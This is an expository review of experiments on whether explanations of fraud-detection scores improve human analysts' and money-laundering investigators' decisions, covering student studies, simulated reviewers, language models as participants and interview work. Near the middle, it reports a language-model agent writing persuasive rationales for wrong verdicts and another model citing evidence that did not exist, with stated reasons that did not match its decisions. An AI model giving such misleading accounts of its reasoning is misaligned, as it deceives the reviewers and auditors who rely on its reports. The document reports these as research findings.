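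The filtered conditional variant came first on insertion, contrastivity and sparsity. The zero baseline came first on deletion, and the uniform variant was the least sensitive to small changes. Reviewers rated only these three variants as more confusing than average. The joint-marginal variant, which they found clearest, didn't come first on any of the five measures. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) suggests that the joint-marginal variant's strong assumption that all fields are independent may be why people use the ordinary marginal variant more often.

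Eight variants are too few to establish a pattern, so the researchers also analyzed individual cases. They tested whether each explanation's scores on the measures predicted how clear reviewers found it and how confident they were, adjusting for case difficulty and reviewer experience. None of the standard measures predicted greater clarity or confidence.

This is good evidence against using the measures to guess what analysts will find clear, but weaker evidence on whether the measures can identify explanations that help people decide. Confidence rose in this study without any visible gain in accuracy, so a measure that predicted confidence would not have been much use to a bank. The paper doesn't report whether any of the measures predicted accuracy, and the effects on accuracy were so close to zero that there was little to predict. The researchers acknowledge that an explanation that describes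 the model faithfully may also be useful to an engineer looking for faults, even if a reviewer finds it baffling.

Researchers in computer vision have trained an automatic score on human judgements to try to close the gap. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* introduces one that predicts which explanations people will prefer. A similar score for fraud explanations could probably have detected the joint-marginal variant's clarity without another experiment. But a score trained on analysts' confidence ratings would favour the most reassuring explanations, whether or not they helped.

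### Is it automation bias?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use the gap between confidence and accuracy to test for automation bias. The gap directly shows a change in calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Being surer with the same accuracy makes reviewers overconfident if their confidence was about right before, but it could be an improvement if they had been too hesitant. The paper doesn't report how often decisions rated "weak", "moderate" and "strong" were correct, so readers can't tell which happened.

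Unchanged accuracy can hide overreliance. People may have followed wrong scores more often when they saw an explanation, or they may have made the same decisions as before and felt better about them.

Reviewers' accuracy fell steeply as the model's error grew, with an odds ratio of 0.19. The paper doesn't give the unit of error, but one more unit would cut a 75% chance of a correct decision to 36%. This doesn't establish that reviewers relied too heavily on the model. The odds ratio covers all conditions together, including the control, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. It doesn't isolate the effect of the model's score either, because reviewers saw the score in every condition. Some cases are hard for people even without a score. For example, a thief who uses the victim's usual address and device would fool most people as well as the model.

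The researchers have published the data from all 3,735 reviews. Feedzai's *SHAP Value Function Evaluation*, the paper's code and data repository, lists analysis scripts for accuracy, confidence, clarity and response time, but none for agreement with the score. According to the paper, the researchers recorded the decision, the model's prediction and the explanation shown for each review. If the public file includes all of that, another researcher could count how often people followed wrong scores in each condition, compare accuracy at each level of confidence, and separate the real payments and the professionals from the rest.

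A reanalysis would probably settle only part of the question. Suppose the reviews were spread evenly, with about 415 in each condition, and the model was wrong on a fifth of them, or 83 per condition. If reviewers who saw no explanation followed half of those wrong scores, the 95% interval for the effect of any one variant would be about plus or minus 15 percentage points, and for all eight variants combined about plus or minus 11. A reanalysis could therefore detect a large increase in overreliance but could easily miss one of five points, and it would be much less precise for the payments alone. It could not show who had changed their mind because of the model, since nobody recorded a decision before seeing the score.

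The worry about confidence is still reasonable, because an analyst who is surer of a decision may be less inclined to ask a colleague or open the order history. Neither study found that extra confidence changed what people did. The 2026 study had no option to escalate, and at the retailer the analysts who saw explanations were more confident but escalated slightly more often than with the score alone.

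### How much practice could explain

People also got faster as they went along, and the study measured by how much. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of cases reviewed, the median decision time was multiplied by 0.79. The paper doesn't say which logarithm it used. If it was the natural one, as is usual in statistics, time falls with the number of cases *n* like this:

$$\text{time}\;\propto\; n^{\ln 0.79}\approx n^{-0.24}$$

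Each doubling of experience then cuts the time by about 15%. This reduction is larger than the effect of almost any explanation in the study, and it matters for experiments in which everyone sees the conditions in the same order.

Jesus and colleagues ran the data-only stage first in the 2021 experiment and found that analysts were slowest in that stage. Each of the three analysts made about 67 decisions with data only and another 67 in the next stage, where the score appeared. If they had started with no practice and learned at the rate measured in 2026, they would have been about 29% faster in the second stage even without the score. They were 25% faster. With base-10 logarithms, the predicted gain would be about 13%, or half the actual gain.

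The retailer's analysts already used the system at work. On the same curve, someone who had already reviewed 10,000 similar payments would gain less than 1% from another 67. How much practice helped therefore depends on how much of the task was new to them, such as the stripped-down screen and having no option to escalate. Practice could account for most of the time that the score seemed to save in 2021 or almost none of it, and it is impossible to tell which because the order was fixed.

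In the third stage of that experiment, the analysts' average time stayed between 43 and 50 seconds per payment with explanations on the screen. If they were still learning at the same rate, it should have fallen from 44.6 seconds to about 35 as they worked through 300 more payments each. So the explanations may have slowed them by 8 to 15 seconds per payment, while practice offset the delay. Or the analysts may have stopped getting faster, in which case the explanations slowed them little or not at all.

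Practice effects are less of a problem in the repeat experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues also used a fixed order, but the analysts became slower when explanations appeared, after they had already worked through two arms. Practice makes people faster, so it can't have caused that slowdown and may have made it look smaller than it was. It is less certain that the score alone saved the analysts six seconds of their own time. By then they had also been through the 2021 experiment, and if they kept improving along the same curve, practice would account for somewhat less than half of that saving.

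Practice did not make the 2026 reviewers more accurate. The odds ratio for the same rise in experience was 0.93, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.06. They probably had little chance to improve, because the paper describes no step for telling them whether they were right. The retailer's analysts in the 2021 experiment got no feedback either. If practice affected them in the same way, it is an unlikely reason for the accuracy they seemed to regain in the third stage.

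## Students, simulated reviewers and language-model agents in place of analysts

The retailer in the first two experiments had only three analysts available, and only five of the 37 people in the study of Shapley variants were professional fraud analysts. Other researchers have tested explanations on students, members of the public, programs that simulate reviewers, and language models. The tests relevant to fraud review mostly found, as the studies of professionals did, that explanations add little accuracy. These results are weaker support than they seem, because a test too crude to detect a benefit would produce the same result.

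### Students judging alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, ran two experiments with 159 people, mostly students. Two of the researchers were at Eindhoven University of Technology and one was at the Dutch bank Rabobank. For each case participants reviewed, a model had made a positive prediction, as a fraud model does when it raises an alert, and they judged whether the model was right. They always saw the case data and the model's score, so only the SHAP explanation varied.

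In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using five fields of census data. They saw ten cases twice, first without SHAP and then with it, and could change their answer the second time. This compares each student's two answers to the same case, so differences in student ability or case difficulty can't distort the result. The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

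A null result like this can mean that the explanation does nothing or that the study was too small to tell. The 2021 experiment at the retailer was too small to tell. An equivalence test separates the two possibilities by reversing the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as some margin, here 5 percentage points, and checks whether the data contradict that. It does so once for a loss of 5 points and once for a gain:

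$$z_{\text{loss}}=\frac{d+5}{SE}\qquad z_{\text{gain}}=\frac{d-5}{SE}$$

Here *d* is the observed difference and *SE* is its standard error. The published results imply that *d* was 1.22 points before rounding and *SE* was 1.18, which gives test statistics of 5.27 and −3.20. At the researchers' strict significance level of 0.005, the first must be above 2.58 and the second below −2.58. Both pass, so the data contradict a loss or a gain of 5 points or more.

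The explanations still affected the students' answers. The same statistics imply that the students changed their answer in about 136 of 978 cases, or one in seven. About 74 of those changes were from wrong to right and 62 from right to wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out.

The researchers ran the equivalence test after seeing the main result. The test also does not exclude a gain of 4 points at that level, which a retailer might welcome. Students who had just answered a question may have been reluctant to change their minds, which would make SHAP look less influential than it is. A more basic problem is that the cases had only five fields. A list of reasons can save effort by picking six fields out of 112, but it is unlikely to save much by ranking five that the reader can already see. Weerts and colleagues themselves expected savings in time and effort only where there were many fields.

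Their second experiment partly fixed this. Its 57 participants, mainly graduate and doctoral students in computer science or data science, judged predictions of school pupils' mathematics results based on 13 data fields. Half saw one set of cases with SHAP and another set without, and the other half saw the reverse. This meant that nobody saw a case twice and each case appeared in both conditions.

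Again SHAP made no significant difference to accuracy, but this estimate was very imprecise, with an odds ratio of 1.13 and a 95% interval from 0.49 to 2.61. If people got 60% of cases right without SHAP, that interval would include anything from 42% to 80% with it. The researchers reported no equivalence test for this task, and the interval is too wide for one with a 5-point margin to have succeeded. Only the task with five fields therefore gives a firm negative result.

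The second experiment also tested whether people can spot a bad alert by its odd-looking reasons. Twenty other students had rated how much each field ought to matter, and the researchers measured how closely SHAP agreed with those ratings. SHAP was not detectably more or less useful when it matched intuition. Participants tended to misjudge cases in which the model's reasons matched intuition, whether or not they saw those reasons, but this result did not meet the 0.005 significance threshold (p = 0.026). If the pattern is real, reasons that look sensible are poor evidence that an alert is correct.

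The explanations did change which fields people thought about. After each case, participants wrote down the reasons for their decision. In one case, 2 of 20 people mentioned the pupil's absences without SHAP, compared with 11 of 29 when absences had a large SHAP value. In another, mentions of plans for higher education rose from 1 of 17 people to 8 of 27. The researchers found such shifts in five of 14 cases, and found no case in which SHAP led people to drop a field they would otherwise have considered. They conclude that large SHAP values can draw attention to fields that people would otherwise ignore. Some of the shifts may be due to chance, since they were the largest differences among many words in small groups. One of the five fields, paid mathematics classes, had a SHAP value close to zero.

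Both experiments are consistent with the repeat at the retailer, where SHAP made almost no difference to the analysts' accuracy. But students have no experience of which reasons are usually false alarms, and that knowledge might let an analyst benefit from the list. Their result therefore makes it less likely that SHAP helps everyone, but it is much weaker evidence about people who know the job.

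### Members of the public and scam messages

Recent experiments with laypeople have used scam messages rather than transactions. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), people with AI support recognised scams more accurately than a control group without it. The gain was largest for scams that people recognise poorly without help, such as fake job offers. Participants under 25 rated the support as less helpful than older participants did, but they were still more accurate than people their age in the control group. At the retailer, by contrast, analysts liked explanations that did not improve their decisions.

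The control group had no AI, so the benefit may have come from the model's verdict and not from its reasons. A warning about a scam message is also easier to verify than a reason for suspecting a payment. The reader can check the message to see whether, for example, the supposed employer wants a deposit before the first day of work.

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) covers a similar task. Participants judged scam and harmless conversations with a detector that explained its output, and gave their opinions before and after. The researchers describe this part as exploratory feedback, not a controlled evaluation, so it cannot show whether the explanations improved decisions.

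### Showing similar past cases

A feature attribution does not show an analyst how often the same reasons have been right in the past. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tried to provide that information in a companion paper, *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*. Their software finds past cases that resemble the alert and plots them as dots, placing the most similar cases closest to the alert and colouring each dot by its true outcome. If 14 of the 20 orders most like the phone order came from honest customers, the analyst has grounds to doubt the score.

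The retailer's analysts asked to see how colleagues had decided similar cases, whereas this plot shows confirmed outcomes. Few laundering cases have confirmed outcomes, and Weerts and colleagues suggest giving unverified cases their own colour.

The software can look for cases with similar data or for cases in which the data affected the model's output in similar ways. If a model first splits payments at $10,000, it sends payments of $9,900 and $10,100 down different branches, even though they may look almost identical to a person. Comparing SHAP values instead of the raw data groups payments that the model treated alike.

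To choose between these options, the researchers simulated a user with a formula. It estimates how strongly the user would believe that an alert is genuine, giving nearer cases more weight:

$$c=\frac{\sum_j y_j/d_j}{\sum_j 1/d_j}$$

Here *y_j* is 1 if past case *j* was fraud and 0 if it wasn't, and *d_j* is its distance from the alert. With frauds at distances 1 and 4 and an honest payment at distance 2, the weights are 1, 0.25 and 0.5, so the belief is 1.25/1.75, or 71%.

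The researchers then tested whether this number ranked genuine alerts above false ones better than the model's own score did. It mostly did on a Dutch bank's fraud data and two public datasets, but it did worse on a third public dataset, the census income data from the student experiment. Comparing cases by their SHAP values gave the best results on three of the four datasets, including the bank's. On the bank's data, the user typically needed about 20 past cases before the method beat the score, so showing only the closest case would probably not be enough.

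The simulated user weighs 20 dots by their exact distances, which is more precise than a busy analyst is likely to be. If a formula can use past cases to produce a better ranking than the model's, the bank could compute that ranking and improve the score. The simulation shows that past cases contain useful information, but not that a person needs to see them as a plot.

Four fraud analysts at Rabobank tried a dashboard with the score, the SHAP values and the plot, and rated its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 on average, but the researchers didn't measure their decisions. The analysts said the plot matched their sense of which detection rules deserve trust. The researchers expect it to help most with kinds of cases an analyst hasn't yet learned to judge.

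### A simulated reviewer for the retailer's payments

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) introduced a more general substitute, a machine-learning model that receives whatever a participant would see and learns to do the participant's task. The purpose is to screen explanation methods cheaply before taking up people's time. Martin and colleagues tried it on the payments from the repeat at the retailer, as follows:

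1. They gathered what an analyst would have had for each payment: 112 fields, the fraud model's score, and the six reasons with their contributions.
2. They trained a new random forest on 1,000 of these payments to predict whether each was fraudulent.
3. They ran it on the 500 payments that the analysts had reviewed with the same explanation method, and calculated percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of attainable revenue lost through wrong decisions.
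4. They repeated this for each explanation method and once with no explanation.

The simulated reviewer is trained on the true outcomes, not on analysts' decisions. It does not get tired, run out of time or trust a neat list too much. Its PDR therefore measures how much information about fraud a learner of this type, with this much practice, can get from the screen. If an explanation does not improve the simulated reviewer's performance, it may contain little that analysts could use, but analysts might not benefit even from an explanation that does.

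An explanation would not help a perfect learner or an ideal decision-maker, but a random forest trained on only 1,000 examples is far from perfect and could benefit from explanations from a model with much more training.

| On screen | PDR, fraud model alone | PDR, simulated reviewer | PDR, analysts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data and score | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
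| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

Martin and colleagues found no reliable difference between the simulated reviewers with and without explanations, which matches the result for the analysts. But the 90% intervals are wide, running from 4.7% to 12.7% for the reviewer without an explanation.

The rows also cover different payments, and some sets led to larger losses than others. The fraud model is the same in every row, so the differences in the first column come from the payments. Compared with that model on the same payments, the simulated reviewer cut losses by 27% without an explanation, 26% with SHAP, 30% with TreeInterpreter and 37% with LIME. On this comparison, SHAP and TreeInterpreter made almost no difference. The larger reduction with LIME is hard to interpret because there were so few frauds. The analysts'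 poor PDR with LIME may partly reflect the payments they reviewed, since the model alone lost even more on them.

Martin and colleagues reasonably took the improvement over the fraud model as a sign that their reviewers were not just copying its score. But the reviewer without explanations also improved on the model, so the result does not show that the others used the explanations.

The simulated reviewers resembled the analysts only loosely on individual payments, and their output predicted the analysts' verdicts no better than the fraud model's score did. Across the three explanation methods, the analysts approved 145 payments that the simulated reviewers would have flagged, and 37% of those were fraudulent. They declined 119 that the simulated reviewers would have approved, and only 11% of those were fraudulent. So the data contained signs of fraud that the analysts missed. However, the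 simulated reviewers had learned from 1,000 recent payments with known outcomes, while the analysts got no feedback.

Martin and colleagues regard the matching results as initial evidence for running simulations before experiments with people, but stress that simulations do not replace those experiments. The evidence is slight, because a simulation that could never detect a useful explanation would also have matched the analysts' results here. A convincing test would need at least one explanation that helps analysts, and nobody has found one for this task.

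They also used the method to test a shorter screen that showed the score and six reasons but none of the other data. With TreeInterpreter, the simulated reviewer did almost as well as before (its PDR was 7.2%, up from 7.1%). With SHAP, its PDR rose from 8.1% to 9.7%, which could be chance, and with LIME it rose significantly, from 10.3% to 15.2%. A shorter screen might save analysts time, but they couldn't check the reasons against other data, such as the note recording that the buyer of the phone has moved house. When the retailer's analysts rated the importance of each field, they also said that all fields matter about equally when a payment is legitimate, so six reasons are a poor basis for approving one.

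One way to predict what analysts will do is to train a program on their past decisions instead of on outcomes. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud dataset with synthetic experts, does not use this method, because a model trained to mimic an expert would share most of its input fields and its way of learning with the fraud model, and so agree with it too often. A study of overreliance that used such a model would find excessive agreement because of how the simulated analyst was built.

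### Language models as participants

Researchers can also use language models to imitate people, by giving them the same instructions as a human participant. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) reported that language models reproduced most of the conclusions of one study of explanations. At JPMorgan, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley tested 14 language models on adapted versions of five human studies, none of them about fraud (*Beyond Proxy Metrics*, 2026).

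One of the five, on reliance, used the same census income data as Weerts and colleagues. People had judged incomes without AI advice, with advice and highlighted fields, or with advice and two similar cases. They did best with the similar cases and worst with the highlighted fields. Kenny and colleagues ranked the three conditions by each language model's accuracy and compared that ranking with the human one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. The correlation averaged 0.67.

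A score of 0.5 or more is weak evidence of agreement, because three conditions can come in only six orders and half of those score that high, so a random order would do so half the time. Four of the 14 language models matched the human order, one came close with a tie, and the other nine swapped two neighbouring conditions. One such swap could reverse the answer for a bank choosing between an explanation and none. The human study's baseline also had no AI advice, so the ranking does not isolate what an explanation adds to an AI score.

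On a second reliance task, classifying text, the language models did so well unaided that advice had little room to help. Analysts working on the retailer's hardest payments do less well unaided, so advice has more room to help them. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models alongside user tests, not in place of them. On this evidence, language models might help researchers choose which explanations to try first, but researchers can't use them to find out whether analysts rely too much on those explanations.

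### An agent that reviews cases and explains itself

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, had a language-model agent do the analyst's job rather than imitate a person, as the models in the studies above did. The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. For each payment, it could look up the transaction details, the fraud classifier's score with the five largest SHAP contributions, the links between the accounts, and the distance to the most similar known frauds and legitimate payments. It then returned a verdict of "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", with a written rationale.

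The payments came from PaySim, a synthetic dataset of mobile-money transactions. Sharma picked 60 on which the classifier was unsure, half of them fraudulent. The classifier alone, with a fraud threshold of 0.5, was right in 43 cases (71.7%), and the agent was right in 39 (65.0%). The agent's answer differed from the classifier's in eight cases, correcting two errors and introducing six. With so few differences, the gap could be due to chance (p is about 0.29), but the extra evidence brought no visible benefit.

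These counts also give the overreliance and underreliance rates, which are missing from the published results of the experiments with fraud analysts. The classifier was wrong on 17 payments, and the agent followed it on 15 of them, an overreliance rate of 88%. The classifier was right on 43 payments, and the agent rejected its answer on six of them, an underreliance rate of 14%. The agent never chose to escalate a payment.

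In all eight disagreements, the score pointed to fraud, but the agent cleared the payment because the nearest legitimate example was closer than the nearest fraudulent one. One of these was a fraudulent payment of 411,566.70 to an account that had already received money from nine different senders. The score was 0.677, and the two largest SHAP contributions both pointed to fraud. In its rationale, the agent called the score the strongest evidence and the nine senders potentially suspicious, but cleared the payment because of the two distances.

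The agent saw only the two nearest examples of each kind, far fewer than the 20 or so that Weerts and colleagues' simulated user needed on bank data. Sharma did not run the agent without SHAP, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the attributions helped or hurt. In the example, the attributions supported the correct decision, but the agent decided against them.

Synthetic data can also contain patterns that real fraud lacks. Sharma found that account balances added up almost exactly for 99.45% of PaySim's frauds but only 21.3% of its legitimate payments, and removed the fields that revealed this. Other artificial patterns may remain, so the 65.0% result doesn't show how well such an agent would do at a bank.

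The agent wrote a coherent rationale for its wrong verdicts too, which is the finding most relevant to analysts. They could not safely treat a well-argued rationale as a sign that the agent was right to overrule the score. No human took part, so it is unknown how many analysts would have accepted those rationales or noticed that the argument rested on two distances.

Torres and colleagues automatically checked some properties of the rationales that a language model gave for synthetic laundering alerts. When the model worked alone, only 62% of the evidence items it cited existed, and it was worse than a conventional classifier at picking out suspicious alerts. When it had to cite documents from a fixed set and pass further checks, 98% of its citations were valid and it outperformed the classifier. The researchers also removed a piece of evidence that the model had cited as critical and reran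 the model to see whether its rationale and decision changed as they should. The model alone scored 0.39 out of 1 on this test, and the full system with all the checks scored 0.76, so even the full system's stated reasons were not always the ones its decision depended on.

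## What money-laundering investigators say about explanations

Researchers have scored fraud analysts' decisions with and without explanations, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment with laundering investigators. The evidence about them is mostly opinion, from interviews and ratings of sample displays. Besides a list of fields, investigators and fraud staff want to see how accounts are connected, how similar cases turned out, reasons they can check, and text they can put in a report. These opinions are useful to designers, but they don't show whether explanations would improve investigators' decisions.

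### Why laundering cases resist experiments

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a decision, and banks rarely learn it. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, cite estimates that about 5% of alerts lead to a report and that law enforcement investigates about 10% of reports. At those rates, of 1,000 alerts, 950 go no further than the bank, 45 become reports that nobody pursues, and five lead to an official investigation, which can take months. Those five are presumably among the most suspicious, so researchers can learn little from them about the other 995.

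Wrongly closed alerts are rarely discovered. An explanation that led investigators to close too many alerts could therefore look like a success, because they would get through more work.

The length of laundering cases also makes large experiments difficult. A participant in Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, said that financial crime investigators have to clear cases within one to three days. This is a deadline, so the hours worked on each case may be fewer. But even at one hour per case, an experiment with 3,500 decisions, as many as in the repeat at the retailer, would occupy three investigators full-time for about 29 weeks.

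Banks are also reluctant to share the cases. The files contain customers' private data, and revealing how a bank detects laundering would help launderers avoid getting caught. Gerlings and Constantiou think this is why researchers tend to study card fraud instead.

Researchers could avoid the problem of unknown outcomes by having a panel of senior investigators decide which old cases were suspicious enough to report, then scoring other investigators against the panel's verdicts. The scores would measure how often investigators agree with experienced colleagues, including when those colleagues are wrong.

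### Twenty-four professionals compare two explanations

The largest set of ratings comes from Na, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*. They argue that a list of fields explains laundering poorly because the crime lies in how money moves. A large transfer could be a wealthy customer's purchase, the proceeds of a theft or a step in a laundering scheme, and an analyst who sees "high value" at the top of a list can't tell from that which one it is. Their cryptocurrency system produces what they call a path-level explanation.

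The name is a little misleading, because the path runs through a hierarchy of concepts, from a general type of anomaly down to specific keywords, rather than from one account to the next. The system combines this path with relevant news and writes a rationale in ordinary language.

The 24 participants had experience with cryptocurrency transactions, anomaly detection or compliance, and the researchers also describe them as anti-money-laundering professionals. Each participant reviewed two suspicious cases, and for each case rated a summary of the transaction's features and the written rationale on five-point scales. The questions covered trust, usefulness, ease of use, consistency, explainability, clarity and willingness to accept the system. The paper reports results for all of these except acceptance, but gives no average ratings.

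The written rationale did better on all six qualities in both cases. The researchers used a paired t-test, which compares each person's two ratings:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *d̄* is the average difference between the two ratings, *s_d* is the standard deviation of those differences, and *n* is the number of people. Readers can recalculate the p-value from *t* and *n*. The table shows the absolute value of *t*.

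| Quality | Case 1: t | Reported p | Recalculated p | Case 2: t | Reported p | Recalculated p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust | 2.35 | <0.004 | 0.028 | 2.30 | <0.001 | 0.031 |
| Usefulness | 3.34 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 4.24 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Ease of use | 3.97 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 3.02 | <0.021 | 0.006 |
| Consistency | 5.00 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 4.46 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Explainability | 6.86 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 5.97 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
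| Clarity | 2.42 | <0.012 | 0.024 | 3.19 | <0.003 | 0.004 |

Several reported values are wrong. With 24 people, the trust results have p-values of about 0.03, rather than the reported values of below 0.004 and below 0.001. A larger panel would not explain the discrepancy, because a *t* of 2.35 can't give a two-sided p-value below about 0.019 at any sample size. The result for ease of use in the second case, however, is stronger than reported.

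The researchers also write that every result had a p-value below 0.001, which contradicts their table. Six of the twelve recalculated p-values are below 0.001. Their abstract makes this claim for trust, usefulness and clarity, but only one of the six results for those qualities has a p-value that low.

All twelve results still pass the usual 0.05 limit. A strict correction for twelve tests lowers the limit to about 0.004, and both trust results then fail, as do clarity in the first case and ease of use in the second. There is good evidence that the panel found the rationale more consistent and better at explaining the alert, but only weak evidence that they trusted it more.

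Dividing *t* by the square root of 24 gives the average difference in standard deviations, a rough guide to how widely the panel shared these preferences. In the first case, it was about 0.5 for trust and 1.4 for explainability. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 68% of people would trust the rationale more, and about 92% would find it better at explaining the alert.

It is unclear what the investigators liked about the rationale. It differed from the feature summary in its prose, expert knowledge and outside context, and any of these could have raised the ratings. Including a version with the same features written as a paragraph would have helped separate the effect of the prose from the effects of the other two. Na and colleagues were also testing their own method against an alternative they had chosen.

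More importantly, the study did not score any decisions. The participants rated explanations of cases that the system had already flagged, and the paper does not mention any false alarms among them. A rationale that made a false alarm sound convincing might have received the same ratings. Na and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the results confirm the system's "audit readiness", but confirming that would require checking whether the rationales were correct.

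### Whom the interviewers asked

Gerlings and Constantiou's study comes closest to the investigators' daily work. They conducted 23 interviews at a European bank in 2020 and 2021, with investigators, the coordinators who distribute alerts, developers and other staff. The bank had a model that scored alerts from its existing rules, and tried using it in two ways. In one, software closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut the investigators' workload by about 20%. In the other, investigators handled the alerts themselves and saw each one labelled as low, medium or high risk.

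One investigator paid little attention to the exact numbers but said that "knowing about this scale absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". Another thought the label could help some people decide but could also bias them. A coordinator worried that investigators would waste time trying to work out why the model had given an alert a high score. Staff wanted reasons in the terms they already used, such as business rules and the customer's usual behaviour. They also needed reasons for auditors, who may ask why an alert was closed. Investigators write a comment when they close an alert, but the software left only a score.

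Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that the bank should either hide the score from investigators or explain it in context, which they think may reduce the bias. The interviews support the concern that the score biases investigators, but nobody tested whether explaining it reduces that bias, and an explanation might increase it.

In *Scenario-Based Requirements Elicitation for User-Centric Explainable AI*, Cirqueira, Nedbal and colleagues (2020) worked with banking fraud experts to write realistic scenarios from which designers could derive requirements. A follow-up, *Towards Design Principles for User-Centric Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* (Cirqueira, Helfert and Bezbradica, 2021), grouped 13 of the experts' tasks into seven requirements. The requirements include similar and dissimilar past cases, relationships within and between cases, the model's reasoning as readable rules, and a statement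 of the model's limits.

Three bank fraud experts then judged the resulting design principles in hour-long interviews. They approved of the principles, though they had not used a tool built on them, and asked for example cases and an interactive prototype. The researchers also cite the student experiments by Weerts and colleagues as showing that SHAP improves decisions on fraud alerts, but those experiments found no significant gain in accuracy.

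For *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk showed two dashboards to five fraud experts at the Dutch insurer Achmea, which used a model to detect fraud in sick-leave insurance. One dashboard ranked the fields and charted their effects, and the other explained the model's output as a set of rules. The experts preferred the rules, which they found clear and concise. The researchers write that the dashboards dramatically speed up the search for fraud, but they report no timings.

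Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed 21 employees of three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. They were developers, compliance and risk staff, and model owners rather than investigators. Interviewees at the two banks that discussed money laundering named investigators as the most important audience for explanations, and one of these banks already gave its investigators SHAP results.

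Their answers are more informative about what supervisors want. The supervisors considered all ten kinds of information on a list relevant to their work on anti-money-laundering models, including the reasons for a particular result and the names of the people accountable. One bank thought supervisors needed only four of the ten, which did not include the reasons for a particular result. The other bank agreed with the supervisors on nine and partly on the tenth. Much of this information would satisfy a supervisor but would not help an investigator decide about a customer.

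Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025, of whom they list only four as analysts and none as a financial crime investigator. A developer and a manager at an AI vendor said that SHAP was not intuitive enough for users. The developer recalled having to rewrite the results of a credit-scoring project in familiar categories because business staff could not follow the SHAP charts. The manager used language models to make SHAP values easier to understand, but another participant warned that a language model's explanation may have little to do with the actual input. These reports are useful, but they come from people who build and sell such systems, so they are second-hand evidence of what investigators want.

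### Four wishes and the tests so far

The wishes below come up repeatedly in these studies and in the panel. The examples are invented and concern a customer that a bank suspects of being a money mule.

| Wish | What the investigator might see | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between accounts | Three of the accounts that paid this customer also paid a known mule | Six auditors traced two cryptocurrency thefts, with time as the only measure |
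| Comparison with past cases | Investigators cleared 14 of the last 20 customers with this pattern | A simulated user, and ratings from four fraud analysts |
| Reasons that can be checked | Eleven deposits on 3 May, all sent on within an hour, with a link to the statement | Automatic checks of a language model's citations on synthetic alerts |
| Text usable in a report | A dated account of the deposits and transfers, ready to edit | Ratings of drafts by six investigators |

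Relations between accounts are easier to study in cryptocurrency, where transactions are on a public ledger. *Tracing the Shadows* (2026) presents AMLGuard, software that follows stolen funds from address to address and draws the route. Its developers recruited six experienced auditors to trace two real thefts. Using only the public websites that list transactions, they took about 25 minutes for one theft and 8 for the other. With an existing commercial tool they took 21 and 5 minutes, and with AMLGuard they took 10 and 3 minutes.

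This is a large saving, but the developers tested their own tool and did not report how complete the auditors' traces were. In a separate test, AMLGuard found only three of the six transfers between blockchains in the theft that took longer to trace. An auditor who accepted its map would have finished sooner but might have missed part of the trail. The software also takes almost seven minutes on average for thefts that cross blockchains, so the auditors may have spent only a few of their ten minutes checking its work. AMLGuard does part of the investigation instead of explaining a model's score. Investigators who ask for relations between accounts may really want this kind of help.

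The income study that Kenny and colleagues reused gives some support to comparing a case with past ones, but the similar cases in that study had known answers, which laundering cases usually lack.

Reasons that an investigator can check have the strongest theoretical support, based on Fok and Weld's argument about verification. But an investigator who confirms that eleven deposits arrived on 3 May still has to judge whether the money was criminal. Torres and colleagues ran their checks automatically, without investigators.

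The evidence on report text is weaker than the published percentages suggest. *Co-Investigator AI* reports that six investigators at a financial technology company rated the system's drafts from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The paper divides these averages by five and presents the efficiency score as a 61% time saving. But nobody timed the work, and 3.06 is close to the middle of the scale. By the same arithmetic, the lowest possible rating would have counted as a 20% saving. The paper also describes a component with an average rating of 5 as having "perfect accuracy".

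Even if an experiment showed that drafts saved writing time, it would not show that investigators decide better. Investigators write the report after deciding to file it, so a good draft could save hours without affecting that decision. A draft that looks finished could also do harm by making investigators less willing to close a case without reporting it. To detect this, an experiment would have to record whether they still decided not to report customers whose activity had an innocent explanation.

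### What ratings can tell a bank

Ratings and interviews are a good way to find out whether people can use a screen. Investigators can point out that a label is unreadable, a chart takes too long to interpret, or the customer's usual behaviour is missing. They can also say whether they would use the tool at all. A developer would have trouble guessing any of this from a model's performance statistics.

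But people can't reliably rate how much an explanation improves their own accuracy, especially in work where they seldom learn the outcome. The retailer's analysts preferred real explanations to placebos but did not make clearly better decisions with them. At the insurer Achmea, fraud experts and data science teams trusted explanations from three techniques, even though the techniques highlighted different fields for the same model.

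Ratings are even less informative about overreliance. People may rate a persuasive explanation highly because it leaves them with no doubts, which helps when the model is right but is dangerous when it is wrong.

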